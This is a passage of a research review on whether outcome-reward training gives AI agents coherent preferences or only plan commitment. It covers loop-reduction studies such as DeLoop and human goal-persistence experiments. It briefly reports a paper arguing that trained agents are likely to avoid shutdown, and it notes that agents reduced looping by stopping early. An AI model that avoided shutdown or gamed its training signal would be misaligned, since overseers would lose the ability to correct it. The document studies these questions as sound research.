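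The equal-return argument is much weaker if the returns are only approximately equal, because a small but persistent advantage could decide which pattern training favors. As a simplified example, suppose the committed pattern starts out nine times as likely as the coherent one, and each round of selection multiplies a pattern's odds in proportion to its score. With equal scores, the odds stay at nine to one however long training lasts. If the coherent pattern scores 1% more in every round, its relative odds grow about 20-fold over 300 rounds, making it about twice as likely as the committed one.

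Mallen regards the model's neglect of reflection as its most important gap. An AI that thinks about its own motives might change them, and he suspects that this could be the main cause of what AIs end up wanting. An agent that noticed its cycle might decide to get rid of it without being rewarded for doing so. The model also leaves out changes after release, when Mallen expects motives to shift as copies exchange information and acquire better memory.

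*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) assumes that an agent learns a goal from the training-compatible goal set, which contains all the goals that fit the rewards given in training. It proves that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. The proof cannot support U6, because a kludge that earns the same rewards need not have learned any goal in the set.

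The lack of pressure also lets wide goals survive. Carlsmith gives the example of collecting as many gold coins as possible, either in the next ten minutes or over all time. If training scores only the first ten minutes, both goals can earn the same reward, and training might produce the all-time goal because it is simpler. He adds that a wider goal could earn more reward if its simplicity freed up the model's resources for collecting coins.

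### Training as a far-sighted optimizer

Wentworth suggests that training could complete a short-sighted agent's preferences, which treats training as a far-sighted optimizer. Training does optimize over a longer horizon than such an agent, because it scores whole episodes and assigns credit to early choices based on how the episode ended.

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell illustrate the argument with two people, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto a swap of topping. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they don't rank anchovy against either of those. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

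John and David could do better by signing a contract in advance. John would sometimes allow the swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would sometimes allow the swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They would set the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. Overall, they would get mushroom less often and pepperoni more often, which both want. Signing would fill the gaps in their joint preferences. Wentworth and Lorell admit that it is odd for traders who ignore the future to plan ahead when they sign contracts, so they suggest leaving the planning to something like training.

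In a comment on *Why Not Subagents*, Thornley replies that this is no longer an argument about what a capable agent would do for itself. An agent that cannot see a missed improvement has no reason to change its preferences, and an agent that does see it can follow the Caprice Rule instead. He accepts that training might make complete preferences hard to avoid.

Within an episode, Wentworth and Lorell have a good point, as the earlier example of the 60 to 40 split showed. But training optimizes the grader's score, whereas the contract helps John and David get more of what they want. If the grader gives 1 for any finished design, the agent gets no extra reward for switching to a design it prefers.

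Where the grader does have a preference, training will teach the agent the grader's ranking for that task. One grader might reward fast code and another short code. The agent could learn a single goal of satisfying whoever is grading, or it could learn a separate habit for each kind of task. Both would score equally well, so having the agent look further ahead within each episode doesn't determine which it learns.

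A far-sighted optimizer can also change what an agent does without changing what it prefers. Thornley gives a case where the agent's preferences are already complete. To add numbers to it, suppose that options A−, A and A+ are worth 0, 10 and 11, and that a short-sighted agent holding A is offered A− in exchange. If accepting leads to A+ in 95% of episodes, always accepting earns 10.45 on average, while refusing earns 10. It would then be better to train the agent to accept A−, even though it prefers A. If accepting leads to A+ in only 60% of episodes, always accepting earns 6.6 on average, and the agent should refuse. Thornley concludes that the argument may have more to do with the value of commitments than with incomplete preferences.

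Training directly scores only what happens within the scoring boundary, but people can include later effects in the score by predicting them. Carlsmith notes that a supervisor might reward an action today because they predict it will increase a company's profits years from now. Similarly, a reviewer might mark down code that they expect to cause trouble in later projects. Training could then favor consistency across projects, to the extent that the reviewer can predict where inconsistency will do harm.

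Developers also choose which trained models to release, and this can act as an outer loop like the one in Krueger and colleagues' experiment. Carlsmith expects such loops to be much weaker than the direct effect of reward on the policy. If a developer releases whichever of eight models performs best on month-long projects, that choice conveys at most three bits of information. It could favor a model that already had consistent preferences, but it could not by itself specify how a model should rank thousands of outcomes.

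## What happens when agents are trained to stop looping

Developers can discourage thrashing without relying on outcome reward, either by penalizing it directly or by training an agent to judge when its plan needs revising. Recent experiments have tried both, and comparing agents before and after training helps show what such pressure changes.

An agent that stops thrashing may have learned a local habit, such as not repeating a call whose answer it already has. It may instead have learned to replan flexibly, keeping a plan that works and changing it when circumstances change. Or it may have a stable goal that it would pursue by other means if the current ones failed, and that would also guide it in other tasks. None of these experiments directly tested whether an agent ranks the same outcomes the same way in different contexts.

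### How DeLoop learns from repeated calls

Chen and colleagues developed a training method called DeLoop, which uses an agent's own loops as examples of what to avoid. They count a step as looping only if the agent repeats an earlier tool call with the same arguments and gets exactly the same result, so rerunning a test after an edit is not a loop if the output has changed. A run counts as looping if it contains at least one looping step.

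This definition covers only the most obvious kind of thrashing. The coding agent that keeps adding and removing a cache could fall outside the definition by writing the cache slightly differently each time.

Most of the experiments used CodeGym, which turns programming puzzles into tasks that an agent solves by calling functions. In one task, the small open model Qwen3-8B had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server and found one at row 3, column 0. It ran the same search twice more and got the same answer, because it had not yet marked that server as visited, though it did so later in the run.

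DeLoop turns this episode into a training pair. The repeated search is the rejected action, and the preferred action is the first later action that is neither a loop nor the same call, in this case marking the server. Both actions share the history just before the repeat, so the agent learns what it could have done at that point. A program can find such pairs by comparing text, without knowing the right answer or whether the run succeeded. Of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B, 82.6% came from runs that failed.

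The training method is direct preference optimization, or DPO. For each pair, it minimizes this loss:

L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here x is the history, y⁺ the recovery and y⁻ the repeated call. π is the policy being trained, and π₀ is a frozen copy from before training. σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.05, controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in probability. The two policies are identical at the start, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the recovery gains probability relative to the repeated call.

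In this method, "preference" means only which of two pieces of text the model is more likely to write after a particular history. It does not involve ranking outcomes.

The loss can fall because the recovery becomes more likely or because the repeated call becomes less likely. In the training logs, all of the improvement came from the repeated call becoming less likely, so DeLoop mainly taught the agent not to repeat calls. The average log-probability of the repeated call fell from −40.6 to −132.6, and that of the recovery also fell, from −44.0 to −51.1. The bracket therefore grew to about 85. Multiplying it by β gives 4.25, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.014.

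### Fewer loops and earlier answers

Chen and colleagues tested the trained models on 300 new CodeGym tasks. The program around each model summarized the model's history whenever it exceeded 4,096 tokens, which made loops more common.

| Model | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
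| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |

The smallest model almost stopped looping but solved hardly any more tasks. Before training, 85% of its looping runs had failed, compared with 68% of its other runs. If loops had caused most of that gap, removing them should have helped more, so hard tasks probably caused both the loops and the failures. The two larger models each solved about 7 points more, which recovered most of the 9 points they had lost from summarizing their histories. Perhaps they could use the steps they saved to make progress on their tasks.

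To see what replaced the loops, Chen and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at 250 points where it was about to repeat itself and recorded its next action. Training lowered the share of repeats from 15.6% to 6.0%. The share of recoveries barely changed, from 20.8% to 19.2%, but the agent now ended the task with an answer 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%.

Some pairs directly train agents to stop early, because the recovery in them was a final answer. But training without pairs that only penalized repeated calls raised the share of final answers to 26.0%, so the pairs can't be the whole explanation. An agent that has finished cannot repeat itself, so stopping early is an easy way to satisfy any training against loops.

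Chen and colleagues prove that some agents can reduce repeated calls only by making fewer calls overall. Suppose an agent cannot tell repeats from new calls, and each call has at least a one-in-five chance of being a repeat. If it makes n calls, it will average at least n/5 repeats, so to average no more than half a repeat per task, it must average no more than 2.5 calls per task.

The trained agent also became more selective about which calls it repeated. Repeating a call is sometimes sensible, since the answer may have changed. Before training, 29.9% of the agent's repeated calls returned something new, and afterward 69.8% did. Shorter runs don't fully explain the drop in loops, because loops also fell from 22.3% to 4.1% of the sixth to tenth steps in runs that got that far.

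Stopping early did no harm on many tasks. On 164 of the 300 tasks, the trained agent averaged four steps or fewer before answering and succeeded in 30.1% of its runs. The untrained agent succeeded equally often on those tasks but took 13 steps. Training with a learning rate about four times as high went too far. Only 0.7% of runs looped, but the agent averaged 1.6 steps and solved just 19.3% of tasks.

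This habit is local, but it responds to context. When the agent can see that it has already made a call, and nothing suggests that the answer has changed, it now tends to do something else. The habit also works to some extent when the record of the call is deleted. Deletion made the untrained agent much more likely to repeat the call, but it had a smaller effect after training. At points where the agent had looped, the untrained agent repeated the deleted call 43.3% of the time and the trained agent 15.0%. Neither could see the record, so the trained agent may have learned to avoid the kinds of calls that often loop, or to guess from the rest of its history that it had made this one.

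Little else about the model seems to have changed. It solved 52 of 182 problems on a separate coding benchmark, compared with 53 before training. Chen and colleagues also counted a pattern closer to indecision, in which the agent calls a function with one argument, then another, then the first again. This made up only 0.3% of the agent's actions before training and 0.1% after. Loops in CodeGym therefore look much more like poor use of memory than indecision, though these puzzles give an agent few competing options.

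### Direct penalties and outcome reward

The dispute about coherent utility concerns training on task completion, which DeLoop never uses as a signal. But Chen and colleagues compared DeLoop with several methods that use task success or penalize loops in other ways. All results below are for Qwen3-8B.

| Training signal | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
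| Repeats paired with recoveries (DeLoop) | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |
| Penalty for each repeated call | 15.0% | 24.7% | 6.4 |
| Pairs of actions ranked by task success | 34.7% | 25.7% | 11.0 |
| Imitation of successful runs | 42.7% | 21.3% | 10.6 |
| One looping score for the whole run | 47.3% | 25.3% | 13.5 |

Training on task success reduced looping, even though the reward did not measure loops. This supports the premise, common to both arguments, that rewarding finished tasks discourages thrashing. But it reduced looping much less than a direct penalty did. The last row suggests that this is because a score given once per run does not identify which steps to change. Even a score based on loops had little effect when it was given that way.

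Penalties also differ from software that blocks loops. When a program refused to rerun a repeated call and returned the earlier result with a warning, Qwen3-8B still tried to repeat itself in 71.3% of tasks, about the same as without the program. After DeLoop training, which changed the model's policy, it tried in 13.6%.

The table lacks the most relevant comparison, which is reinforcement learning on task success alone. Chen and colleagues did not run it because the reward is too sparse for the small model to learn much from. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) come closer to this comparison in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on ALFWorld's household chores, with and without a penalty each time the agent received an observation it had already seen in that episode. The penalty was one-fortieth of the reward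 for success, so 20 repeated observations would cancel half of that reward.

In rooms not encountered in training, 61.8% of the steps taken by the agent without the penalty still produced a repeated observation after 100 rounds of training, compared with 36.6% for the penalized agent. The penalized agent also found its target object in 85.9% of episodes, compared with 64.8% for the agent without the penalty. After an invalid action, the penalized agent's next action was valid 64.2% of the time, compared with 50.8% for the other agent.

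Longer training on task success does not necessarily remove the repetition. Dupty and colleagues retrained an agent with GiGPO, an established method without the penalty. It succeeded in 89.1% of episodes in familiar rooms, yet 45.3% of its steps repeated an action or an observation. The agent trained with the penalty succeeded in 95.3%, and 11.5% of its steps were repeats. An ALFWorld episode allows 50 steps and the GiGPO agent used 32 on average, so it could often waste steps and still finish. Outcome reward only weakly discourages repetition when a task leaves steps to spare, so an agent can become fairly reliable while continuing to thrash.

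The penalty probably does more than reduce repetition. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the penalized agent succeeded 78.3% of the time, against a published 65.0% for GiGPO, although the two repeated themselves about equally often. The penalty also doesn't depend on which outcome the agent is pursuing. It rewards nothing and applies equally to every kind of repeated observation, so an agent could avoid it by wandering through new places. When the penalized agent failed, it had usually kept exploring new states until it ran out of steps. It had learned to search more widely and to respond somewhat better to errors.

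### How far the habit spreads

The case for plan commitment is stronger if training can adjust one general tendency more easily than it can make all of an agent's rankings consistent with each other. DeLoop offers some evidence about how general such a tendency can be.

After training only on CodeGym, Qwen3-8B made 6.9 pointless duplicate calls per task on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, down from 16.6. It looped in 6.4% of runs on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of web research, down from 22.4%. Qwen3-32B, also trained only on CodeGym, looped in 54.5% of ALFWorld runs, down from 64.9%, and its success rate rose from 33.6% to 42.5%.

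Chen and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3-8B on a mixture of pairs from CodeGym, ALFWorld and Terminal-Bench, then tested it in two environments that had supplied no pairs. The training made the agent less likely to repeat itself in both, but no better at choosing what to do instead. Looping fell from 73.7% to 40.9% of runs in AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps, and from 96.5% to 83.5% in ScienceWorld, a text game about school science. Success was already low and fell slightly, from 7.0% to 5.8% in AppWorld and from 3.5% to 1.5% in ScienceWorld.

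The effect also spread unevenly. Training only on pairs from other environments left looping on CodeGym almost unchanged, at 55.3%. A single general tendency should have produced a larger change, so the model seems to have learned something partly general and partly specific to the tasks it trained on.

An aversion to repeated calls that spreads across puzzles, terminal commands and web research can make an agent work steadily on all three. This steadiness doesn't show that the agent is pursuing a single goal, because the aversion is compatible with any ranking of outcomes in each domain.

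### Learning when to replan

Avoiding repeated calls is a simpler skill than knowing when to reconsider a plan. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, studied the second skill in two environments. In one, an agent moves through a network of points toward a target, seeing only nearby connections. The other is Crafter, a survival game modeled on Minecraft, with 22 achievements such as making tools and collecting diamonds.

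In the first experiment, Llama-3.3-70B was instructed, without further training, to write a new plan at fixed intervals. Some agents planned before every action, some every two, four or eight actions, and some never. In both environments, agents did best when they planned at an intermediate frequency. Those that planned before every action wrote the most text and did worse than agents that planned less often.

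Paglieri and colleagues counted how often an agent in the network returned to the point it had occupied two steps earlier. Some backtracking is necessary because the agent sometimes reaches a dead end. Agents that planned at every step backtracked most, and agents that never planned also backtracked a lot. A plan made behavior steadier only if the agent kept it for a while.

Paglieri and colleagues describe the harm from excessive planning as k · f · (1 − Q), where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans and k is a constant. The harm grows with planning frequency unless the plans are perfect, in which case it is zero. An agent that keeps replacing poor plans resembles the agent with noisy estimates, which kept switching between two equally good routes. The formula is only a way to think about the results, and nobody measured its terms. Frequent planning also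 fills the agent's context with text, which could hurt performance by itself.

They then tried to teach a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to decide when to plan. With reinforcement learning alone, the agent that could write plans did worse in Crafter than the agent that only chose actions. But when the model first learned to imitate 1,024 games played by a larger model, reinforcement learning produced an agent that planned, followed its plans and revised them when needed. The larger model had planned every 2 to 12 steps in 16 different styles. The resulting agent outperformed one that had imitated the same actions with the plans removed.

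Reward therefore improved replanning that this small model had already learned from examples, but did not produce useful replanning by itself. This fits the finding that reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the policy it starts from. Current models start with far more experience of planning than Llama-3.1-8B did, so they may not need the separate step of training on examples.

This is the best evidence here of flexible replanning. As training went on, the agent planned less often and kept each plan for longer, but it could still interrupt a plan. In one game it dropped what it was doing when its health was low, planned a search for food, ate, and then made a new plan to continue, which a rule of never reconsidering would not allow. Its flexibility had limits, though. In another game it planned to make an iron pickaxe, collected the iron, and then tried to make the tool without a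 furnace within reach.

Paglieri and colleagues also penalized some agents for each token of planning. Agents trained with a higher penalty planned less often and more briefly, with little effect on their scores. This looks like how a utility maximizer would respond to a higher penalty. But each agent trained under only one penalty, so the experiment does not show that a single agent would adjust if its penalty changed. Some earlier penalties on frequent planning had made agents stop planning altogether.

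After reinforcement learning, the agent also followed human-written plans. With these plans, it took about 20 attempts to complete Crafter by mining a diamond, which no agent had done alone, and it built a shelter by sealing itself into a cave, which it had never done in training. The models trained only by imitation followed human plans less reliably.

In this case, training on reward made the agent better at carrying out whatever plan it had, including plans it would not have written, as plan commitment predicts. But an agent with a stable desire for achievements might also have followed these plans, because they were good advice. A sharper test would be to give the agent a clear plan for something worthless and see whether it follows it.

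Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, tried to isolate commitment by storing the plan outside the model. In this agent for puzzle games, ordinary code holds the current plan and the language model consults it. The agent never abandoned its plan with this store in place, but without it, the agent abandoned the plan at every step that could be scored. The result is weak evidence, because it comes from one game and two usable runs, and the agent never completed a level. Arjmandi also scored the agent without the store against a plan that the program computed in the background and never showed it, so the agent could hardly have kept to that plan.

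### Less switching with no training at all

Wang and colleagues' penalty on changes of approach is a useful comparison because it acts only while the model is writing and does not change the network's weights. Any steadiness it produces therefore cannot come from making the preferences stored in those weights coherent.

The penalty made models steadier. On the AIME 2024 contest problems, DeepSeek-R1 used 5.7 switching words per answer instead of 13.8, and the average distance between them grew from 580 to 942 tokens. A model could still change its approach without using one of the penalized words, so these counts may overstate the effect.

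Less switching was only loosely related to better answers. With the penalty, QwQ-32B-Preview used 14% fewer switching words on AIME 2024 and gained almost 6 points of accuracy. On graduate-level science questions, it used 65% fewer and gained 1.5 points. It matters which switches the penalty prevents. *SmartSwitch* (2025), a later study of the same problem, describes switching as a necessary part of reasoning and only hasty, frequent switching as a fault.

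A penalty can also last too long. On AIME problems from 2022 and 2023, Wang and colleagues tried several durations at the penalty strength they eventually chose. Accuracy was 35.2% when the penalty covered the first 300 tokens of each new idea, 39.8% at 600 and 37.1% at 700. The differences are small and uneven, but they give no reason to think that more persistence is always better. The penalty lasts equally long whether an idea is promising or hopeless, so it imposes a local habit of persistence, and any flexibility has to come from the model.

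### Persisting with a plan that is failing

If training rewards persistence too indiscriminately, agents will probably sometimes stay with plans that are not working. Tests of this prediction use finished models whose training is mostly unknown, so they can show whether agents do this but not whether pressure against thrashing caused it.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave agents questions about fictional people and events and a small collection of documents to search. One question asked which organization the curator of an invented event had founded. Some documents led to the answer, and others led through the event's organizing committee to an irrelevant company. Before the agent began, the experimenters inserted ten fabricated steps into its history. In one version, these steps followed the documents that led to the company, and in the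 other, they were equally long but concerned unrelated documents. The inserted steps did not count toward the agent's limit of 12 calls.

Eight of nine models were less likely to find the productive trail after the dead end than after the neutral history. The drop was by far the largest for Qwen3-Next, which switched in 87% of runs after the neutral history and 23.5% after the dead end. For seven others, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points, and MiniMax M2.5 showed no drop. Every model except Qwen3-Next still left the dead end in more than 80% of runs.

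People often stay with a failing project because they feel responsible for it. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) traces research on this tendency, called escalation of commitment, back to the 1970s. Xiao and Yu tested models for a similar effect by describing the same ten steps either as the agent's own work or as notes from a previous assistant. They detected no difference in any model. If anything, Qwen3-Next switched less when the work was described as someone else's.

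A simpler explanation is that the agents followed the leads already in their context. The false trail gave them names to search for, while the neutral history contained no trail to follow. The prompt also told the agent to continue from where it had left off, so some of the persistence was instruction-following. When the experimenters let agents reach the dead end on their own, many finished before they had a fair chance to leave it, but those that got the chance generally switched. The experiment therefore shows that recent context influences what agents do next, to a degree that varies greatly between models, but it gives little sign that the agents valued past effort.

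Models also seem to ignore past effort when they are told the prospects. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gave gpt-oss-120B written scenarios about whether to continue a project, with and without a sentence about money already spent. The sentence changed the model's choices by less than 2 percentage points in all 12 versions of the test, compared with about 35 points in people. But the scenarios stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. A search agent following a wrong lead has to discover that for itself, which may be harder than ignoring past effort.

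In *Hell or High Water* (2025), agents did not reliably find a backup plan, even after receiving messages that a function was unavailable and that they should try a different one. Much larger models did far better than small ones, which suggests that the failures came more from a lack of skill at replanning than from excessive commitment. The study is old by the standards of the field, and it left out the best commercial models of its time.

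A more direct measure of commitment comes from a fishing game in which people tend to keep pursuing a goal well after a better one is available. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) ran each of several models through the game 40 times and estimated how much better an alternative had to be before the model abandoned its goal, which is close to a switching margin. Most models differed from the human average. The human data had been public for some time, so a model that did resemble people might have learned the pattern from that data. The game also measures how long a model keeps a goal within one session, which is weak evidence of what it would choose in the next.

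### Plans inside a Sokoban network

All of this evidence comes from behavior, but researchers have also looked for the plan itself inside a small network that plays Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. The network learned the game by reinforcement learning, and it solves 4.7% more puzzles when it gets extra time to process the opening position before it moves, which suggests that it uses the time to plan.

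*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes using probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity, to look for the network's plan. The most useful probe predicted, for every square on the board, the direction in which the network would later push a box from it. Together these predictions make up most of a solution. When the researchers altered the internal activity to change the probe's prediction, the network's later pushes changed too. The plan therefore helps produce the moves.

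*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the mechanism in more detail. The network's channels are layers of internal activity laid out like the board, and many of them each represent a tendency to move in one direction, either soon or later. Planning seems to consist partly of extending paths of these moves from square to square.

The network can revise its plan within an episode. In one level, it first planned to push a box down and to the right, then changed the plan and did something else. How it decides to revise is unclear. The 2024 study found no sign that it holds several plans at once or compares their values to pick the best. The probes may have missed such a mechanism, but the network's steadiness does not by itself require one.

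These results also cannot show whether the network has consistent preferences. Sokoban has only one kind of success, with every box on a target, so the network never has to rank different outcomes. The technique could still help distinguish commitment to a plan from commitment to a goal. An experimenter could overwrite the network's plan with one that leaves a box stuck in a corner. If the network carried out the bad plan, that would suggest it tends to execute whatever plan it holds. If it repaired the plan before the box got stuck, something in the network must be steering it toward a solved puzzle.

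## Persistence in people whose preferences are inconsistent

The invented coding agent with cyclic preferences among three designs showed that plan commitment can stop thrashing without making preferences consistent. People are a real example. They often finish degrees and building projects that take years, even though their preferences can depend on how someone asks about them, as psychologists have known for decades.

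### Two restaurants on a grid

In *Intention beyond desire*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested whether people commit to a goal when nobody asks them to. Fifty students each moved a hungry character across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two equally distant restaurants. The experimenters asked them to take as few steps as possible, offered a bonus for efficient play and never mentioned commitment. They warned the students that each move had a 10% chance of going astray.

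In the tenth and last round, as soon as a student moved toward one restaurant and away from the other, the program pushed the character one square in the opposite direction. The restaurant the student had been heading for was now two steps farther away than the other one, on a trip of about ten steps. 35 of the 50 students still went to it. A planning program that maximized expected reward, with a little random noise in its moves, never did so in 50 runs.

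*Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 50 new people, and 56% persisted. Carelessness does not explain this, because the same people ended up at the worse restaurant in only 1.8% of the nine earlier rounds.

The students might still have been maximizing something, if avoiding the effort of working out a new route was worth two extra steps to them. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Intentional Commitment as Goal Perseverance in Human Planning* by pausing the game after each push. With a pause of either two or five seconds, 30% of people persisted, compared with 70% without a pause. Lack of time to think seems to explain much of the effect. But each pause group had only 20 people, and 30% still persisted on a map where the better route is obvious, whereas the planner never did.

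People also gave up options before anything had gone wrong. In another experiment in the 2023 study, players came to a fork with two equally short paths. One led to a single restaurant, and the other kept both restaurants within reach. Players who had taken four steps before the fork chose the path to a single restaurant 86% of the time. In an online replication, the figure was 64%, and it fell to 34% when the fork came at the very start. People seem to keep their options open until they have settled on a goal, and then prefer to close them. This is not evidence against coherent utility, since a maximizer can break ties in any way.

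A third game gives a rough estimate of people's switching margin. Players collected dots from a screen that always showed two. Whenever a player took one, a new dot appeared, so each choice was between an old dot and a new one. When one dot was five steps farther away than the other, players chose the farther dot 17% of the time if it was old and 4% of the time if it was new. In the statistical model Cheng and colleagues fitted to all the choices, being the old dot was worth about 0.8 of a step. This is much smaller than the two steps most people gave up in the restaurant game, so people do not seem to have one fixed margin across tasks.

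The margin also depends on whether other people are present. In the 2025 study, 86% of people persisted when somebody sat behind them reading a book, and 92% did when another person played alongside them on the same map. The restaurants and the bonus were the same as for people who played alone. A coherent utility function could account for this if being watched is part of the outcome, since people may care about looking decisive. But dividing outcomes that finely would make even the committed agent with cyclic preferences count as coherent.

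### Progress and momentum

In *Building momentum*, Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025) studied persistence over hundreds of choices. Their players collected tokens in three suits: cats, hats and cars. Seven tokens of one suit earned 10 points, and an incomplete suit earned nothing. In each round, a player picked one suit to try for. Within a block of 30 rounds, one suit might yield a token 80% of the time and the other two 20%. A different suit became the best in the next block. Players knew the odds changed between blocks but had to find out which suit was now best.

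Players could switch suits without penalty, and they kept the tokens they had already collected. Switching therefore caused neither the lost progress nor the repeated work that made the coding agent's switches wasteful.

Suppose a player has four of the seven hats when the odds of a hat fall to 20%, and has no cats when the odds of a cat rise to 80%. Finishing the hats will take 3/0.2 = 15 rounds on average, and collecting seven cats will take 7/0.8 = 8.75. The player should switch to cats and can return to the hats later. In the first two experiments, with 44 and 49 people, players facing conflicts like this tended to choose the suit they had made the most progress on.

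Sticking with an almost finished suit can be sensible for someone who wants points soon. Aenugu and O'Doherty allowed for this by building a planner that gave more weight to earlier points and estimated how long each suit would take. In rounds where the planner's choice differed from the fullest suit, people still chose the fullest suit more often. They also completed fewer suits than the planner did, especially when the odds were most uneven. In the first experiment they did only slightly better than a program that always tried for the fullest suit, and in the second they did no better.

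The players were not merely repeating their last choice. They often left the fullest suit for a while and then came back to it. Aenugu and O'Doherty explain this with a quantity they call momentum:

momentum = share of the goal completed × current rate of progress

In the example, the hats have a momentum of 4/7 × 0.2, or about 0.11, while the cats have none because the player has not collected any. Someone who followed momentum alone would stay with the hats. The full model adds a small bias for each suit, so a player may still choose an empty one. It also estimates the rate of progress from experience. Each failed attempt lowers this estimate only a little, so a suit that has been going well stays attractive for some time after its odds drop sharply.

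The momentum model predicted people's choices better than the planner did, even when Aenugu and O'Doherty let the planner learn the odds slowly or imperfectly. A fourth experiment separated the two explanations more clearly by giving the suits targets of four, six and eight tokens. A player with two of four cats and six of eight cars needs two more tokens for either suit, but has 50% of the cats and 75% of the cars. The momentum model again fitted best, though it did not reproduce people's tendency to avoid the suit with the middle target.

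In a third experiment, 67 players were told how uneven the odds were in each block, but not which suit was best. They did better but still fell short of the planner. Aenugu and O'Doherty also compared momentum with a simpler strategy of finding the suit with the best odds and staying with it. Momentum better described 72% of players without the extra information and 58% of those with it. Among the informed players, the 42% better described by the simpler strategy completed more suits than the rest.

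That simpler strategy is a form of plan commitment, and at its best it performed about as well as the planner. Momentum did too in simulations where the odds drifted gradually, but it fell behind when they reversed suddenly. For some tasks only, these results support P3, the claim that a committed agent can earn as much reward as one with coherent utility. Momentum also takes much less computation than forecasting each suit's future, so a learner with limited resources might do well to rely on it.

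### Why people hold on to goals

In their 2025 review *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly propose three benefits of persistence that a single laboratory task can miss.

One explanation for persistence is that it saves mental effort. Someone who has decided what to cook for dinner can ignore every other recipe and plan only the shopping. This cannot be the whole explanation, because people readily change how they pursue a goal while refusing to reconsider the goal itself. A cook who cannot find lasagne sheets may drive to another shop instead of making something else. Holton and colleagues also cite an experiment in which adults and children who had just chosen a goal stuck with it after learning what it would require, although they had not yet put any work into it.

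Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, found evidence that commitment narrows attention. Thirty people filled a net with one kind of seafood at a time and lost the contents if they switched to another kind. They stayed with their current catch longer than a near-optimal planner would have. As the net filled, better offers of other seafood lost influence on their decisions faster than bad news about their own catch did. In a separate memory test, people were better at remembering where a picture of their current catch had appeared, and those with a larger memory advantage tended to persist more.

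This resembles the rule of reconsidering on proven failure, since people keep checking whether their own plan still works but pay less attention to alternatives. Among 26 patients with brain damage, those with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, were less committed and scored better. This region also helps represent the value of options, so the damage may have changed both the patients' commitment and what they valued, and the result doesn't establish that the two are separate.

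**Shielding a choice from temptation.** People often prefer a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one while both are distant, then change their minds when the smaller one is close. Hyperbolic discounting, a standard model of this, divides a reward's value by 1 + kD, where D is the delay and k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 per day, and a person can have $50 on day 10 or $100 on day 13. On day 0 the rewards are worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and 100/14, or about 7.1, so the person plans to wait for the $100. On day 10 they are worth 50 and 100/4 = 25, so the person takes the $50.

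A person who decided on day 0 and did not reconsider would get the $100 even though their preference still reversed on day 10. This fits P2's account of commitment, in which the plan prevents the inconsistency from affecting what the person does. Holton and colleagues think that goals may also make temptations less noticeable. They cite an experiment in which reminding people of a goal, such as studying, slowed their recognition of a word for a competing temptation, such as "basketball." They acknowledge that researchers have done little to explain how this shielding works.

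**Sustaining effort when reward is distant.** People may take up football for their health or to see friends, but during the match they want to win. Wanting to win gives them something to act on from moment to moment, which a general wish for good health does not. This explanation is less favorable to P2, because adopting a goal does change what a person wants. But the change may last only as long as the project, as with the agent that preferred whichever design it was working on. Holton and colleagues describe a child who spends half an hour building a tower and happily knocks it down after placing the last block.

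### Preferences that depend on the question

None of these experiments on persistence measured whether people's preferences were consistent. The evidence for inconsistency comes from other research, much of it on pairs of bets. In a typical pair from *Evaluation Scale or Output Format*, one bet offers a 28-in-36 chance of winning $10 and the other a 3-in-36 chance of winning $100. Their average payoffs are close, at $7.78 and $8.33. Most people choose the likelier win when picking between the bets, but most put a higher price on the less likely one when pricing each bet.

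Suppose somebody values the long shot at $9 and the likelier win at $7, but would choose the likelier win over the long shot. Their preferences form a cycle, because they prefer the long shot to $8, $8 to the likelier win, and the likelier win to the long shot. A trader could sell them the long shot for $9, swap it for the likelier win, and buy that back for $7. The person would end up with no bet and $2 less.

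Researchers have reproduced these reversals for more than half a century, according to *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports them among customers of a Las Vegas casino, so they are not confined to students playing for small sums. *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk* notes that more than half of responses can be reversals, though only for bets designed to produce them. The rate in everyday decisions may be much lower.

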